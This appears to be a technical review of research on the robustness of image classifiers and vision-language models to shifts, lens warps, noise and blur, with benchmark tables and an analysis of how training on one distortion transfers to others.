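Since 2018, engineers have trained image models on billions of pictures from the web, and many expected the variety to make the models robust. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test on two of these models: OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion captioned web images, and DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images. They resized each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped it to a 224-by-224 square, and moved the crop by one pixel, as if the camera had turned very slightly.

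The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet photographs for which the model's label changed. It also gives the share for which the model's internal description of the image changed enough to alter which of about 1,300 other images in the same category it matched most closely.

| Model | Label changed, random shift | Label changed, worst shift | Closest match changed, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
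| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 14% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 6% | 34% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 15% | 43% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 7% | 38% |

OpenCLIP's labels were no steadier than those of ResNet-50, and ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, did slightly better than both web-scale models on every measure, so scale alone had not solved the problem. The last column, which contains the paper's headline figure of about 40%, reports the results of a very strict test. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally close matches, and a tiny change in the features is enough to change which one is closest. The first two columns matter more for a classifier, and they show a modest effect.

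Shifman and Weiss also found a simple way to make models less sensitive to shifts. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and the model sees only the highest-scoring crop. A shifted photograph contains almost all the same crops, so the formula usually picks the same one. For DINOv2, this cut the changes in closest match from 38% to about 5%, but lowered accuracy by one or two points. This approach can't correct for a fisheye lens, because the image contains no undistorted crop of a chair near its edge.

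### Standard tests for blur, noise and perspective

Most robustness research in these years studied distortions that change how an image looks rather than where things appear in it. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, became the standard test. It applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital faults such as heavy compression to ImageNet photographs, at graded strengths. To score a model, researchers add up its errors on each kind of distortion over all strengths, divide by the errors of an older reference network, and average the ratios over all kinds. The ImageNet-C distortion most like that of a lens is elastic warping, which stretches the picture like a rubber sheet. The later OpticsBench tests lens blur but not geometric distortion.

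ImageNet-PD tests perspective distortion using ImageNet photographs warped to look as if they were taken from the left, right, top or bottom. In *LCM* (Chippa, Chhipa and colleagues, 2024), a standard ResNet-50 scored 76.1% on the original photographs, 65.8% on the right view, 65.2% on the left, 63.4% on the top and 61.2% on the bottom. These losses of 10 to 15 points are close to the loss from random rotations and shifts.

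A Möbius transformation produces these images. It treats a pixel at (x, y) as the complex number z = x + iy and moves it to (az + b)/(cz + d), where a, b, c and d are chosen constants. The transformation preserves angles, so a very small square stays a square, though its size and orientation depend on where it is in the picture. Real perspective does not preserve angles, as Chippa and colleagues point out, and neither does the warp that turns an ordinary photograph into a fisheye one. ImageNet-PD is therefore only a rough imitation of a tilted camera. Still, a network can lose a sixth of its accuracy on it, even though small shapes stay intact and only their size, orientation and arrangement change.

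Training a model on similar distortions is also an easy way to reduce the loss. Chippa and colleagues warped training photographs with a simpler formula, log(kz + c). The retrained network scored 72% to 73% on all four views and still scored 76% on the originals. General-purpose methods that blend photographs or cover parts of them raised scores by zero to six points.

### Vision-language models under 49 distortions

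VLM-RobustBench, which Saxena and colleagues published in March 2026, extended this kind of test to models that answer questions about images. They used 42 distortions at three strengths each and seven changes with no strength setting, such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 distorted versions of every image. They tested 11 models with downloadable weights and 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families. Nine of them answered directly. The averages below exclude the other two, which are Qwen models that write out their reasoning first.

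The team used 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which cover professional and academic subjects and have ten options each. They also asked every question without the image. Including the image raised accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro. Distorting a picture can't lower accuracy much if the model barely uses it, so MMBench is the more informative of the two.

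The table shows how many percentage points the two largest families lost on MMBench, at low, middle and high strength.

| Distortion | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |
| Elastic warping | 0.8 / 6.0 / 25.3 | 0.8 / 7.9 / 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 / 4.7 / 10.9 | 1.6 / 7.2 / 13.4 |
| Glass blur | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
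| JPEG compression | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |

The largest loss for any model was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B under strong upsampling. Saxena and colleagues gauge the severity of a loss by dividing it by the benefit of having an image. Qwen3-VL-4B, for instance, scored 88.4% with the image and 40.2% without it, a benefit of 48.2 points. Strong upsampling lowered its score by 26.3 points, or 55% of that benefit. Averaged over the nine models, strong upsampling removed 66% of the benefit and strong elastic warping removed 54%.

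How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much it lowered the models' scores. Mild glass blur, which scrambles pixels over very short distances and is hard to see, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average. Cutting the brightness to a tenth, which leaves an image almost black, lowered them by 1.6 points according to the paper's main comparison. That figure is probably too low, because the paper's breakdown gives 4.0 points for the Qwen models, which were among the more robust. Both figures are smaller than the drop from glass blur.

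Stronger distortions did not always do more damage. On MMBench, 30% of model-distortion pairs did not follow the expected order of low, middle and high severity. The clearest case is glass blur, which did the most damage at its mildest setting. Its stronger settings use more smoothing, which may partly hide the scrambled pixels, though the team did not test this. Some of the other reversals are likely due to chance, since each MMBench question is worth 0.12 points and nine questions are enough to produce a one-point difference.

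### How much of this is geometry

Saxena and colleagues conclude that current models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". They suspect this is because a vision transformer learns what ordinary image patches look like. Warping or scrambling an image produces patches outside that range, while darkening or compressing it does not change the arrangement within each patch. Theory suggests the same mechanism for fisheye images. The study did not test this explanation, for example by comparing models with different patch sizes.

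The result for elastic warping is the best evidence for the local geometry explanation. Elastic warping moves neighbouring regions by different amounts, as a lens does, but in random directions. Both families in the table lost less than one point at the mildest setting, six to eight at the middle one and about 25 at the strongest. One would expect a steady rise like this if local geometry were the cause. However, the test did not include a human comparison, and some of the pictures at the strongest setting may be hard for anyone to recognise.

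Upsampling produced the largest losses in performance, but the result is harder to interpret. The paper lists enlargement factors of 1.5, 3 and 6 but does not explain whether the program then cropped the picture back to its original size, and the implications for lenses depend heavily on this. If it did, a model at the strongest setting saw only one thirty-sixth of the original, and its mistakes reflect missing content. If it did not, enlarging removed nothing from the picture, and the models' own resizing must have caused surprisingly large losses.

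Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, a larger drop than 39 of the 42 graded distortions caused at full strength. Mirroring it from left to right lowered them by 6.9 points. But mirroring reverses the correct answer to any question about left and right, while the answer key stays the same. It also reverses any writing in the picture. Some of the resulting errors are therefore not failures of recognition, as with the upside-down 6.

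Simple geometric changes did fairly little harm. The suite included rotation by up to 30°, shearing by up to 25° and a perspective warp, and none of them was among the five most harmful distortions for any of the nine models on MMBench. The fifth-worst distortion for Qwen3-VL-30B lowered its score by 5.7 points, so a 30° rotation lowered it by no more than that. "Spatially fragile" therefore seems too broad a description. These models cope fairly well when a simple rule moves the whole picture, but badly when neighbouring parts move in different ways. A fisheye lens falls somewhere in between, since it bends the picture smoothly and by the same rule every time. VLM-RobustBench has no fisheye setting, so its exact place is a guess.

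Neither larger size nor explicit reasoning made models much more robust. Qwen3-VL-4B and the 30-billion-parameter version each lost more than a tenth of their original accuracy in 3.8% of the 133 settings. InternVL3.5-4B did so in 9.8%, so the model family mattered more than the number of parameters. Under the worst distortion on MMBench, the Qwen models that reason in writing lost 29.5 and 30.8 points, while models of the same sizes that answer directly lost 26.3 and 30.2. On MMMU-Pro, the larger reasoning model lost 23.1 points, compared with 9.0 for its direct counterpart, partly because the reasoning model started with much higher accuracy.

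Rankings of models by their errors on distorted images can reflect differences in general accuracy rather than robustness. By the ImageNet-C method, Qwen3-VL-30B made 62.9% as many errors under distortion as Gemma 3, the reference model. On clean images, Qwen was wrong 9.3% of the time and Gemma 14.7%, a ratio of 63%, so nearly all of Qwen's advantage was already present without distortion.

### Robustness or familiarity

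The models in VLM-RobustBench lost almost no accuracy under heavy JPEG compression but a great deal under elastic warping. One explanation is that compression leaves the layout of the picture intact. Another is that the web is full of compressed photographs and has very few warped ones, so the models had already trained on compression but not on warping. If the second explanation is right, a good score on JPEG images reflects that training and would not predict how a model handles a distortion it has not seen.

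Azulay and Weiss drew the same distinction for shifts. A fully invariant system gives the same answer when any pattern is shifted, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training data. Their networks, trained on randomly cropped photographs, had learned partial invariance. Their answers were fairly stable under shifts when the test images were also crops, but much less stable when the photograph sat in a black frame.

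When a model trained on web data recognises distorted images, it is difficult to tell whether it can handle unfamiliar distortions or was trained on similar images, because few people know what the training set contained. Results on ordinary test suites cannot settle this. Researchers could remove every image that resembles the test distortions and train the model again, which is expensive, or devise distortions that hardly occur online, as the benchmark LAION-C does. Action cameras and doorbell cameras have surely put many fisheye images on the web, so if a model was trained on billions of web images, its training set probably included some. The model might therefore recognise a moderately bent chair but fail on an equally strong warp that no commercial lens produces.

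In the one-pixel tests, OpenCLIP changed its label after one in 18 random shifts. These results are evidence against the more optimistic view of scale, because nearly every training set includes objects at slightly different positions. If exposure to variety were enough, it should have worked best for small shifts.

### Whether models can tell that an image is distorted

A model that recognised a lens distortion could in principle compensate for it. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can recognise distortions. It applied 27 distortions at five strengths to 100 photographs and asked 18 models to choose the correct description, such as "Gaussian blur, level 3", from four options. The models had to get both the type and the strength right without seeing the original photograph. Random guessing would score 25%.

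The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%. GPT-5.4, the only closed model in the test and no longer OpenAI's newest, scored 51.6%. It scored 38.4% on the faintest distortions and 72.9% on the strongest. Reasoning in writing lowered the score in four of the five model pairs that allowed a comparison.

People also found the task difficult. Three annotators with imaging experience answered 256 of the questions, averaging 60.2% individually and 65.7% by majority vote. They identified the type of distortion correctly 83.6% of the time, but made more mistakes about its strength. With a sample this small, the plausible range for the majority vote is about 59% to 72%, so the study doesn't show that people are better than the best model overall.

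The difference between the annotators and the models seems more real on rotation. The annotators' majority vote was right every time, although they saw only about nine images for each type of distortion. The models averaged 60%, and their accuracy varied more than on any other distortion, from below 40% to above 80%. They averaged only 32% and 33% on two distortions that displace small parts of the picture.

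Identifying a distortion and recognizing objects despite it are separate skills, and they may even conflict. If a classifier were completely invariant to rotation, it would produce the same features for an upright and a tilted chair, and later layers could not use those features to detect the tilt. A model could therefore score low on *DistortBench* and still recognize objects well. However, a low score does suggest that users cannot rely on a general-purpose model to notice an unusual lens and correct for it unprompted.

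### Perception errors in current frontier models

None of these distortion tests includes the strongest closed models of late 2026. Some recent work measures how well those models see ordinary pictures, which at least gives a baseline. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 544 questions that are easy for people, about a fifth of them public. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them, and another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is.

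The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and groups of four close variants of a question. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of all wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. The researchers kept only questions that at least one of five earlier models had failed at least once, so the set over-represents known weaknesses and does not measure the error rate in everyday use.

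Most distortion tests, including VLM-RobustBench, show a model each distorted image once and report the average. A model that gets an undistorted image right on one attempt and wrong on the next would add errors to both the undistorted and distorted results. An average can also hide answers that changed in opposite directions. Saxena and colleagues found that at high distortion strength on MMBench, 6.3% of answers went from right to wrong and 1.8% from wrong to right, so 8.1% changed while accuracy fell by only 4.5 points.

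Other recent benchmarks give conflicting results on how well frontier models see. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people had been able to solve, and the best of eight models reached only 65.6%, even with three attempts at each. *FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra outscored people on spatial judgements in real images, such as which of two objects is closer to a third. The model answered 94.2% of the questions about relations correctly, against 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of the questions about distances and counts, against 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are approximate. In simulated scenes, people outscored every model without special training.

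That last result makes it hard to describe the newest models as simply bad at spatial judgement, since at least one of them judges distance better than people do on real photographs from ordinary cameras. But distance judgements depend on the size and position of objects in the image, and a fisheye lens changes both. Scores on undistorted pictures can't show whether the models would still judge distance well in fisheye images, just as ResNet-50's score of 76% on upright photographs didn't show how it would perform on rotated ones.

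## What training on one distortion does for another

Retraining a classifier on photographs with one kind of warp usually repairs its failures on that warp. If the retraining also helps with other warps, a robot with three different lenses can use one set of weights instead of three. Experiments on this kind of transfer have found anything from almost no benefit to most of the benefit of training on the second warp directly.

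### Twenty networks and nine kinds of image

Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2018, alongside their tests of people. They trained 20 networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as chair, dog and bottle. Each network was a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs instead of the usual 1,000.

The team used ordinary colour photographs and eight altered versions: greyscale, low contrast, blur, a filter that keeps only fine detail, phase noise (which disturbs where light and dark patterns fall), rotation by quarter turns, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. During training, a program distorted each photograph at a strength it picked at random from those used in the later tests.

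Nine of the networks each trained on a single kind of image for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). These networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortions they had trained on, so a standard network can handle strong distortions of these types after training on them. The amount of training data may matter, since Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, fine-tuned networks for noise and blur on only 250 photographs of dogs, and those networks still performed well below people.

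A network trained on one distortion gained little on others. Compared with the network trained on colour photographs, it did slightly better on a few and worse on some. The result was starkest for salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to a person, but a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

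Nine more networks each trained with uniform noise on half of their images and one of the nine kinds of distortion on the other half. They did better than the specialists on the distortions in their training and on a few others. However, they trained for 200 epochs instead of 100, which may account for most of the improvement, since a network trained on uniform noise for 200 epochs was more accurate on that noise than one trained for 100.

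The last two networks trained on eight of the nine kinds of image, leaving out one of the noises. Both reached high accuracy on all eight, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise they had missed, where guessing would score 6.25% and a specialist in that noise scored over 70%. Training on the eight other kinds, including the other noise, therefore closed at most about an eighth of the gap between chance and the specialist's score. Both networks trained for the full 200 epochs, so short training can't explain the failure.

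The result applies most directly to severe noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, when applied, replaced between 10% and 95% of the pixels. Before adding uniform noise, the program removed the colour and cut the contrast to 30%, so the picture stood out less against the noise. The only geometric change in the set was rotation by quarter turns, which has little in common with a lens warp.

Training on distortions also changed which mistakes the networks made. An ordinary network tends to give the same answer for many hard images: ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture "bottle". Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the 2018 data. For each pair of categories, they compared how often the first was mistaken for the second with how often the second was mistaken for the first. Where the two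 rates differed, the average gap was 0.141 for all the networks together and 0.042 for people. It was 0.030 for networks trained on a single distortion and 0.025 for those trained on mixtures of noise. But these two groups had gaps in only 50% and 58% of pairs respectively, compared with 71% for people, so training removed the strong one-way errors without reproducing the human pattern.

### Training on one range of fisheye distortion

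The closest fisheye counterpart comes from Athwale and colleagues, who used Swin as a baseline for their own lens-aware model. Swin is a standard vision transformer that computes attention within small square windows and gradually merges neighbouring patches. It receives no information about the lens. The team trained a separate Swin network on each of four bands of the distortion parameter ξ, using 260,000 images from 200 ImageNet categories.

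They then warped all 30,000 test images at ξ = 0.4, which lies outside every band. In another test, they replaced the spherical lens formula with a fourth-degree polynomial whose coefficients varied randomly between images.

| Training band | Range of ξ | Accuracy at ξ = 0.4 | Accuracy with the polynomial formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 to 0.05 | 33.9% | 33.5% |
| Low | 0.2 to 0.35 | 87.9% | 70.2% |
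| Medium | 0.5 to 0.7 | 78.7% | 42.3% |
| High | 0.85 to 1 | 40.1% | 25.6% |

The very low band is almost the same as ordinary photographs, so its score of 33.9% is roughly what a classifier would get on a moderate lens warp if it had never trained on one. Guessing would score 0.5%. Even the worst transfer here is far better than the near-total failure that Geirhos and colleagues found when they trained on one type of noise and tested on another.

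Transfer was strong between neighbouring levels of distortion and weak between distant ones, as theory suggests. However, the network trained on the high band did better than the one trained on the very low band, even though the high band begins 0.45 above the test value and the very low band ends only 0.35 below it. The lens formula may explain this, because equal steps in ξ do not change the image by equal amounts. If the centre of the image is kept at the same scale, a ray at 60° from the axis lands 1.35f from the centre at ξ = 0.4, where f is the focal length, compared with 1.65f at ξ = 0.05 and 1.19f at ξ = 0.85. By this measure, an image warped at 0.4 is closer to the high band than to the very low band. Ranking all four bands by how far their nearest edge is from the test value on this measure gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Athwale and colleagues did not test this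 explanation, and four networks are too few to confirm it.

The polynomial results are harder to interpret. The medium-band network scored 36 points lower when the formula changed, and the low-band network 18 points lower. But the polynomial test also mixed many strengths of distortion, while the other test used only one, so the drop may be due to strength as much as to the formula. The results still show that training on one family of simulated lenses can leave a network unprepared for another, which matters because describing most real lenses takes a polynomial or something similar.

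These results come from synthetic warps of ordinary photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. At that size, an object squeezed towards the edge keeps very little detail, so the losses may be larger than they would be at full resolution. The team also switched off random cropping, shearing and shifting, which engineers normally apply during training. This isolates the effect of the lens, but it may also have made the networks unusually dependent on exact geometry.

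Results on perspective distortion suggest that changing the formula need not reduce accuracy so much. In *LCM*, training on photographs warped with one formula recovered most of the accuracy lost on photographs warped with another, though neither formula imitates a fisheye lens.

### Transfer between noise and blur

Noise and blur are nearly opposites, since noise adds fine detail to an image and blur removes it. In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network, on noise, blur or both, always leaving half of the training images clean. The table gives the results on Caltech101, a collection of photographs of common objects. Each score is the area under the curve of accuracy against distortion strength, so 1 would mean perfect accuracy at every strength.

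| Training images | Score on noisy images | Score on blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Clean and noisy | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Clean and blurred | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Training on noisy images barely improved recognition of blurred ones, and training on blurred images did not improve recognition of noisy ones. A single network could still learn both, though it scored 0.03 lower on blur than a network trained only on blur. On Caltech256, a larger image collection, the gap was 0.02 on noise and 0.05 on blur.

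Dodge and Karam also examined which patterns individual units in the networks responded to. After fine-tuning, some units had apparently stopped responding to anything. Switching off a feature makes sense if noise makes it unreliable, but the same feature might have been useful under blur.

To address this, they kept all the specialists and added a small network that estimates how much weight to give each one's output. This combination scored 0.80 on noise and 0.72 on blur. But it needs three full networks of 135 million parameters each, and the small network learned to choose only among clean, noisy and blurred images, so a third distortion would need another specialist.

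Different kinds of blur have more in common. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) fine-tuned VGG16 for three epochs on several mixtures of sharp and blurred ImageNet photographs. Defocus spreads each point into a disk, horizontal motion spreads it into a short line, and camera shake spreads it along a random curved path. The table gives the percentage of images whose correct label was among the network's top five predictions.

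| Training images | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Horizontal motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 90.9 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp and defocus 4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 81.1 |
| Sharp and defocus 8 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Sharp and defocus 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
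| Defocus 8 only | 16.1 | 67.0 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |

Training on camera shake helped with every kind of blur in the table. Camera shake follows random paths with short movements in many directions, so some of its images resemble horizontal motion blur and others resemble defocus. Training on defocus helped with camera shake but lowered accuracy on horizontal motion by two or three points. Defocus spreads each point into a disk, which blurs the image equally in every direction, so the training images are never sharp along one axis and smeared along the other.

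The network in the last row was trained without sharp images in the mixture. It had the highest accuracy of all at defocus of radius 8, by half a percentage point, but labelled only 16% of sharp photographs correctly. Its accuracy on horizontal motion fell from 83% to 28%. Specialists may therefore lose some accuracy on other images because their training set has no clean images, rather than because of the distortion itself. Geirhos and colleagues trained each specialist on only one kind of image, although most kinds included a setting with little or no distortion.

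### Scoring the overlap between two distortions

These comparisons are easier to make with a common scale. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, define a network's robustness to a distortion as its accuracy on distorted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones. Let G(a→b) be the gain in robustness to distortion b that comes from adding distortion a to the training images. The overlap between distortions 1 and 2 is then

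O = max{0, ½ [G(1→2) / G(2→2) + G(2→1) / G(1→1)]}.

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other distortion divided by the benefit of training on the distortion being tested. The score is 1 if the two distortions are identical and 0 if training on either one doesn't help with the other.

Based on the figures from Vasiljevic and colleagues, training on defocus of radius 4 gives 21% of the possible gain at radius 8, and training at radius 8 gives 48% of the possible gain at radius 4, so the overlap is 0.34. For defocus of radius 8 and camera shake, the fractions are 81% and 52%, and the overlap is 0.66. Two different kinds of distortion can therefore have more in common than two strengths of the same kind. For noise and blur in the Caltech101 results, the overlap is about 0.07, assuming the networks were equally accurate on clean images.

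Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of the 15 distortions in ImageNet-C, using photographs from 100 categories and two network designs. They left half of the images in each training batch undistorted. The two designs gave very similar results. The noises overlapped strongly with one another. All the distortions that damage texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped, but less strongly.

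The team then looked for distortions that overlapped with none of the 15 in ImageNet-C, and found two. One paints the border of the picture a single shade, and the other covers a random square. Image shear was also a candidate but not one of the two, so it must have overlapped with at least one ImageNet-C distortion.

Tests on published networks supported the scores. DeepAugment, a method that trains on photographs altered by another network, had cut errors on ImageNet-C's noises, blurs and pixelation from 81% to 59% of the reference network's errors. On images with a covered square, its errors rose from 63% to 72% by the same measure. Two of the other three robust networks also did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both new distortions. A network can therefore become much more robust on a standard benchmark while becoming less robust to a simple distortion that the benchmark omits.

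### When noise training carries over

Laugros and colleagues found strong transfer between types of noise, but Geirhos and colleagues found none. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, help explain the difference. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fine-tuned it with Gaussian noise added to half of each batch. This noise changes each pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. They tuned the strength of the noise and found that a standard deviation of 0.5 worked best, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

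Training with noise at one well-chosen strength raised average accuracy on the twelve ImageNet-C distortions that are not noise from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean photographs fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%. Training with noise strengths drawn at random from several weaker values raised average accuracy on the twelve distortions to only 45.2%.

| ImageNet-C distortion | Before noise training | After noise training |
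|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 27% | 38% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 53% | 62% |
| Defocus blur | 39% | 47% |
| Zoom blur | 36% | 42% |
| Elastic warping | 45% | 50% |
| Motion blur | 39% | 43% |
| Contrast | 39% | 39% |
| Fog | 46% | 44% |

Transfer between types of noise was much larger. Training another network on speckle noise, which is not one of the 15 test distortions, raised its accuracy on impulse noise (ImageNet-C's version of salt-and-pepper noise) from 24% to 49%.

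Rusak and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2018 result to the far stronger noise that Geirhos and colleagues used. Two other differences may have contributed. The 2020 team started from a trained network, and reported worse results when it trained from scratch. It also kept clean images in every batch. No experiment varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unclear. Both results can be correct, because a network may learn to tolerate moderate noise in general but need direct training on noise that hides most of the picture.

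The gain on elastic warping is the most relevant one for lenses, because training on noise, which moves nothing in the image, improved accuracy on a distortion that moves everything. The gain was modest, and accuracy on warped images was still 26 points below accuracy on clean ones. Noise training probably makes a network rely less on fine texture. That would help with the texture that elastic warping disturbs, but not with the larger shapes it changes.

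*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explains the failures on fog and contrast. Any image is a sum of patterns of different spatial frequency, from broad, gradual changes in brightness to detail that varies from one pixel to the next. Noise has a relatively large share of its energy in the fine detail, so a network trained on it learns to depend on the broad patterns, which fog and low contrast alter.

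Adversarial training, which uses images with tiny changes computed to mislead the network, shows how large such a trade-off can be. Rusak and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way. It classified 53% of pixelated images correctly, against 45% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 6% of images with fog, against 46%. The two networks scored the same on elastic warping.

The frequency account covers what a distortion adds to an image or removes from it. But a lens warp mostly moves parts of the image, and it may make objects look quite different while barely changing the overall balance of frequencies. Predictions about lens warps therefore need a measure of similarity between distortions that also accounts for shape.

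### Similarity as a predictor

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, built a measure of this sort. An augmentation is any change that engineers make to training images to add variety. The team passed images through an ordinary network before and after each change, and recorded the average shift in its last layer of features, f. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a test distortion is

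d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖,

where f̄(c) is the average shift that the distortion causes and the minimum runs over 100,000 random samples a from the scheme. Taking the minimum, not the average, means that a scheme counts as similar if even a few of its images come close to the distortion.

Mintun and colleagues chose the minimum because of an experiment in which they trained networks on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of training images with impulse noise fell almost to zero. A network apparently needs only occasional examples of a distortion to learn to handle it.

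To test the measure, the team used all 512 possible subsets of nine simple changes, five geometric and four affecting colour, as training schemes for small CIFAR-10 photographs. For 12 of 15 test distortions, schemes at a smaller distance from the test distortion tended to produce lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). Brightness was an exception, perhaps because a single average describes it poorly.

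Training on images made by overlaying shifted copies of a photograph unexpectedly reduced errors on motion blur, although no training image contained motion blur. The overlaid copies look like a blur, so the training set still included a distortion similar to the one being tested. The same problem affects any claim that a network has generalised to an "unseen" distortion.

Mintun and colleagues chose ten new distortions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, before seeing how any method performed on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 found the two sets about equally hard, with errors on 58.1% of ImageNet-C images and 57.7% of the new ones. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, reduced the error rate to 49.3% on ImageNet-C but only to 56.6% on the new set. AugMix, which overlays several altered copies of each photograph, kept more of its benefit, with error rates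 of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new set.

The new CIFAR-10 set includes three distortions related to lenses. "Pinch and twirl" squeezes and rotates the picture around a point, "ripple" bends it in waves, and "chromatic aberration" shifts the colours relative to one another. The table shows the error rates.

| Training method | Pinch and twirl | Ripple | Chromatic aberration |
|---|---|---|---|
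| Standard | 11.3% | 21.6% | 42.9% |
| AutoAugment | 10.7% | 23.5% | 31.8% |
| AugMix | 8.3% | 12.1% | 19.2% |
| Patch Gaussian | 8.8% | 21.5% | 59.5% |

AugMix, whose altered copies include rotated, shifted and sheared ones, did best on all three distortions. It cut the error on ripples almost in half without having trained on them. Patch Gaussian, which trains on noise, did not help with ripples and raised the error on chromatic aberration by 17 points. These results fit the idea that geometric training transfers to geometric distortion and noise training does not, but two other results don't. AutoAugment, a set of training changes that a search program selected, also includes geometric ones but slightly raised the error on ripples. Patch Gaussian helped with pinch and twirl almost as much as AugMix did.

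On ImageNet, training transferred less well to a warp. One of the ten new distortions tested there imitates refraction, as through a rippled surface. The standard network had an error of 42.8% on it. The best of seven robust training methods lowered that to 39.2%, but three did worse than the standard network. All seven had cut the error on ImageNet-C by 3 to 17 points.

### Recent work on unseen distortions

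Later work has raised benchmark scores without removing the dependence on similarity between training and test distortions. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained on a mixture of computer-generated pictures, pictures repainted in other styles and standard random changes. They scored 93.5% on the distorted version of CIFAR-10 and 50.9% on that of TinyImageNet, the best results on those tests at the time. These scores are averages over familiar kinds of distortion, so they alone do not predict accuracy under a new lens.

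*DARA* (2026) tested transfer more directly, in a system that recognises individual animals from photographs. Its method adds small correction modules to a network and a router that chooses among them. On distortions left out of training, it ranked matching photographs more accurately than ordinary fine-tuning and AugMix did on all four collections of animal photographs. In a further test, the system was trained on one herd of cattle and then identified animals in distorted photographs of another. Its mean average precision was 39.3%, well above the 28.7% for ordinary fine-tuning but below the 45.9% for retraining the entire network on distorted images.

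Much research still trains and tests models on the same distortion. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) reports that its models transfer to five new collections of images, including aerial and medical ones, but in each case the models were trained, fine-tuned and tested on the same type of distortion. Matching works even for very unusual distortions, as *LAION-C* (2025) confirmed by fine-tuning a large transformer on the benchmark's distortions. Such high scores show that distorted images still contain enough information for recognition, but not whether a model could use it without the extra training.

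### Conditions for transfer between lenses

Training on one distortion helps with another when at least some of the training images resemble the new distortion in the features the network uses. Looking similar to people is not enough, as the two noises in the 2018 experiment showed, and neither is belonging to the same named category. For lenses, the position and shape of objects in the final image are therefore a better guide to transfer than the parameter ξ or the name of the formula. Two lenses with different formulas but nearly the same curve of distance against angle should be almost interchangeable as training data.

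A broad mixture is also the sensible choice for an engineer who does not know which lens will come next, since the added variety reduces accuracy only slightly. Vasiljevic and colleagues lost less than one point at defocus radius 8 when they trained on four radii instead of that one, with sharp images in both mixtures. Mintun and colleagues found that adding a few augmentations similar to the test corruption lowered error much more than adding many dissimilar ones raised it. A model trained on ξ from 0 to 1, with several lens formulas and plenty of ordinary photographs, should therefore do nearly as well on each lens as a specialist, and much better than a specialist on the others. Moderate noise can also be included, but the results on warping suggest that it would add only a few points.

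Gangopadhyay and Wong offer some support for this approach outside classification. They adapted depth and segmentation models using simulated distortion and no fisheye photographs, and results on fisheye images improved for several backbones and datasets. They caution that smaller models may need more carefully chosen training images, since the large models they adapted had already learned from tens to hundreds of millions of images.

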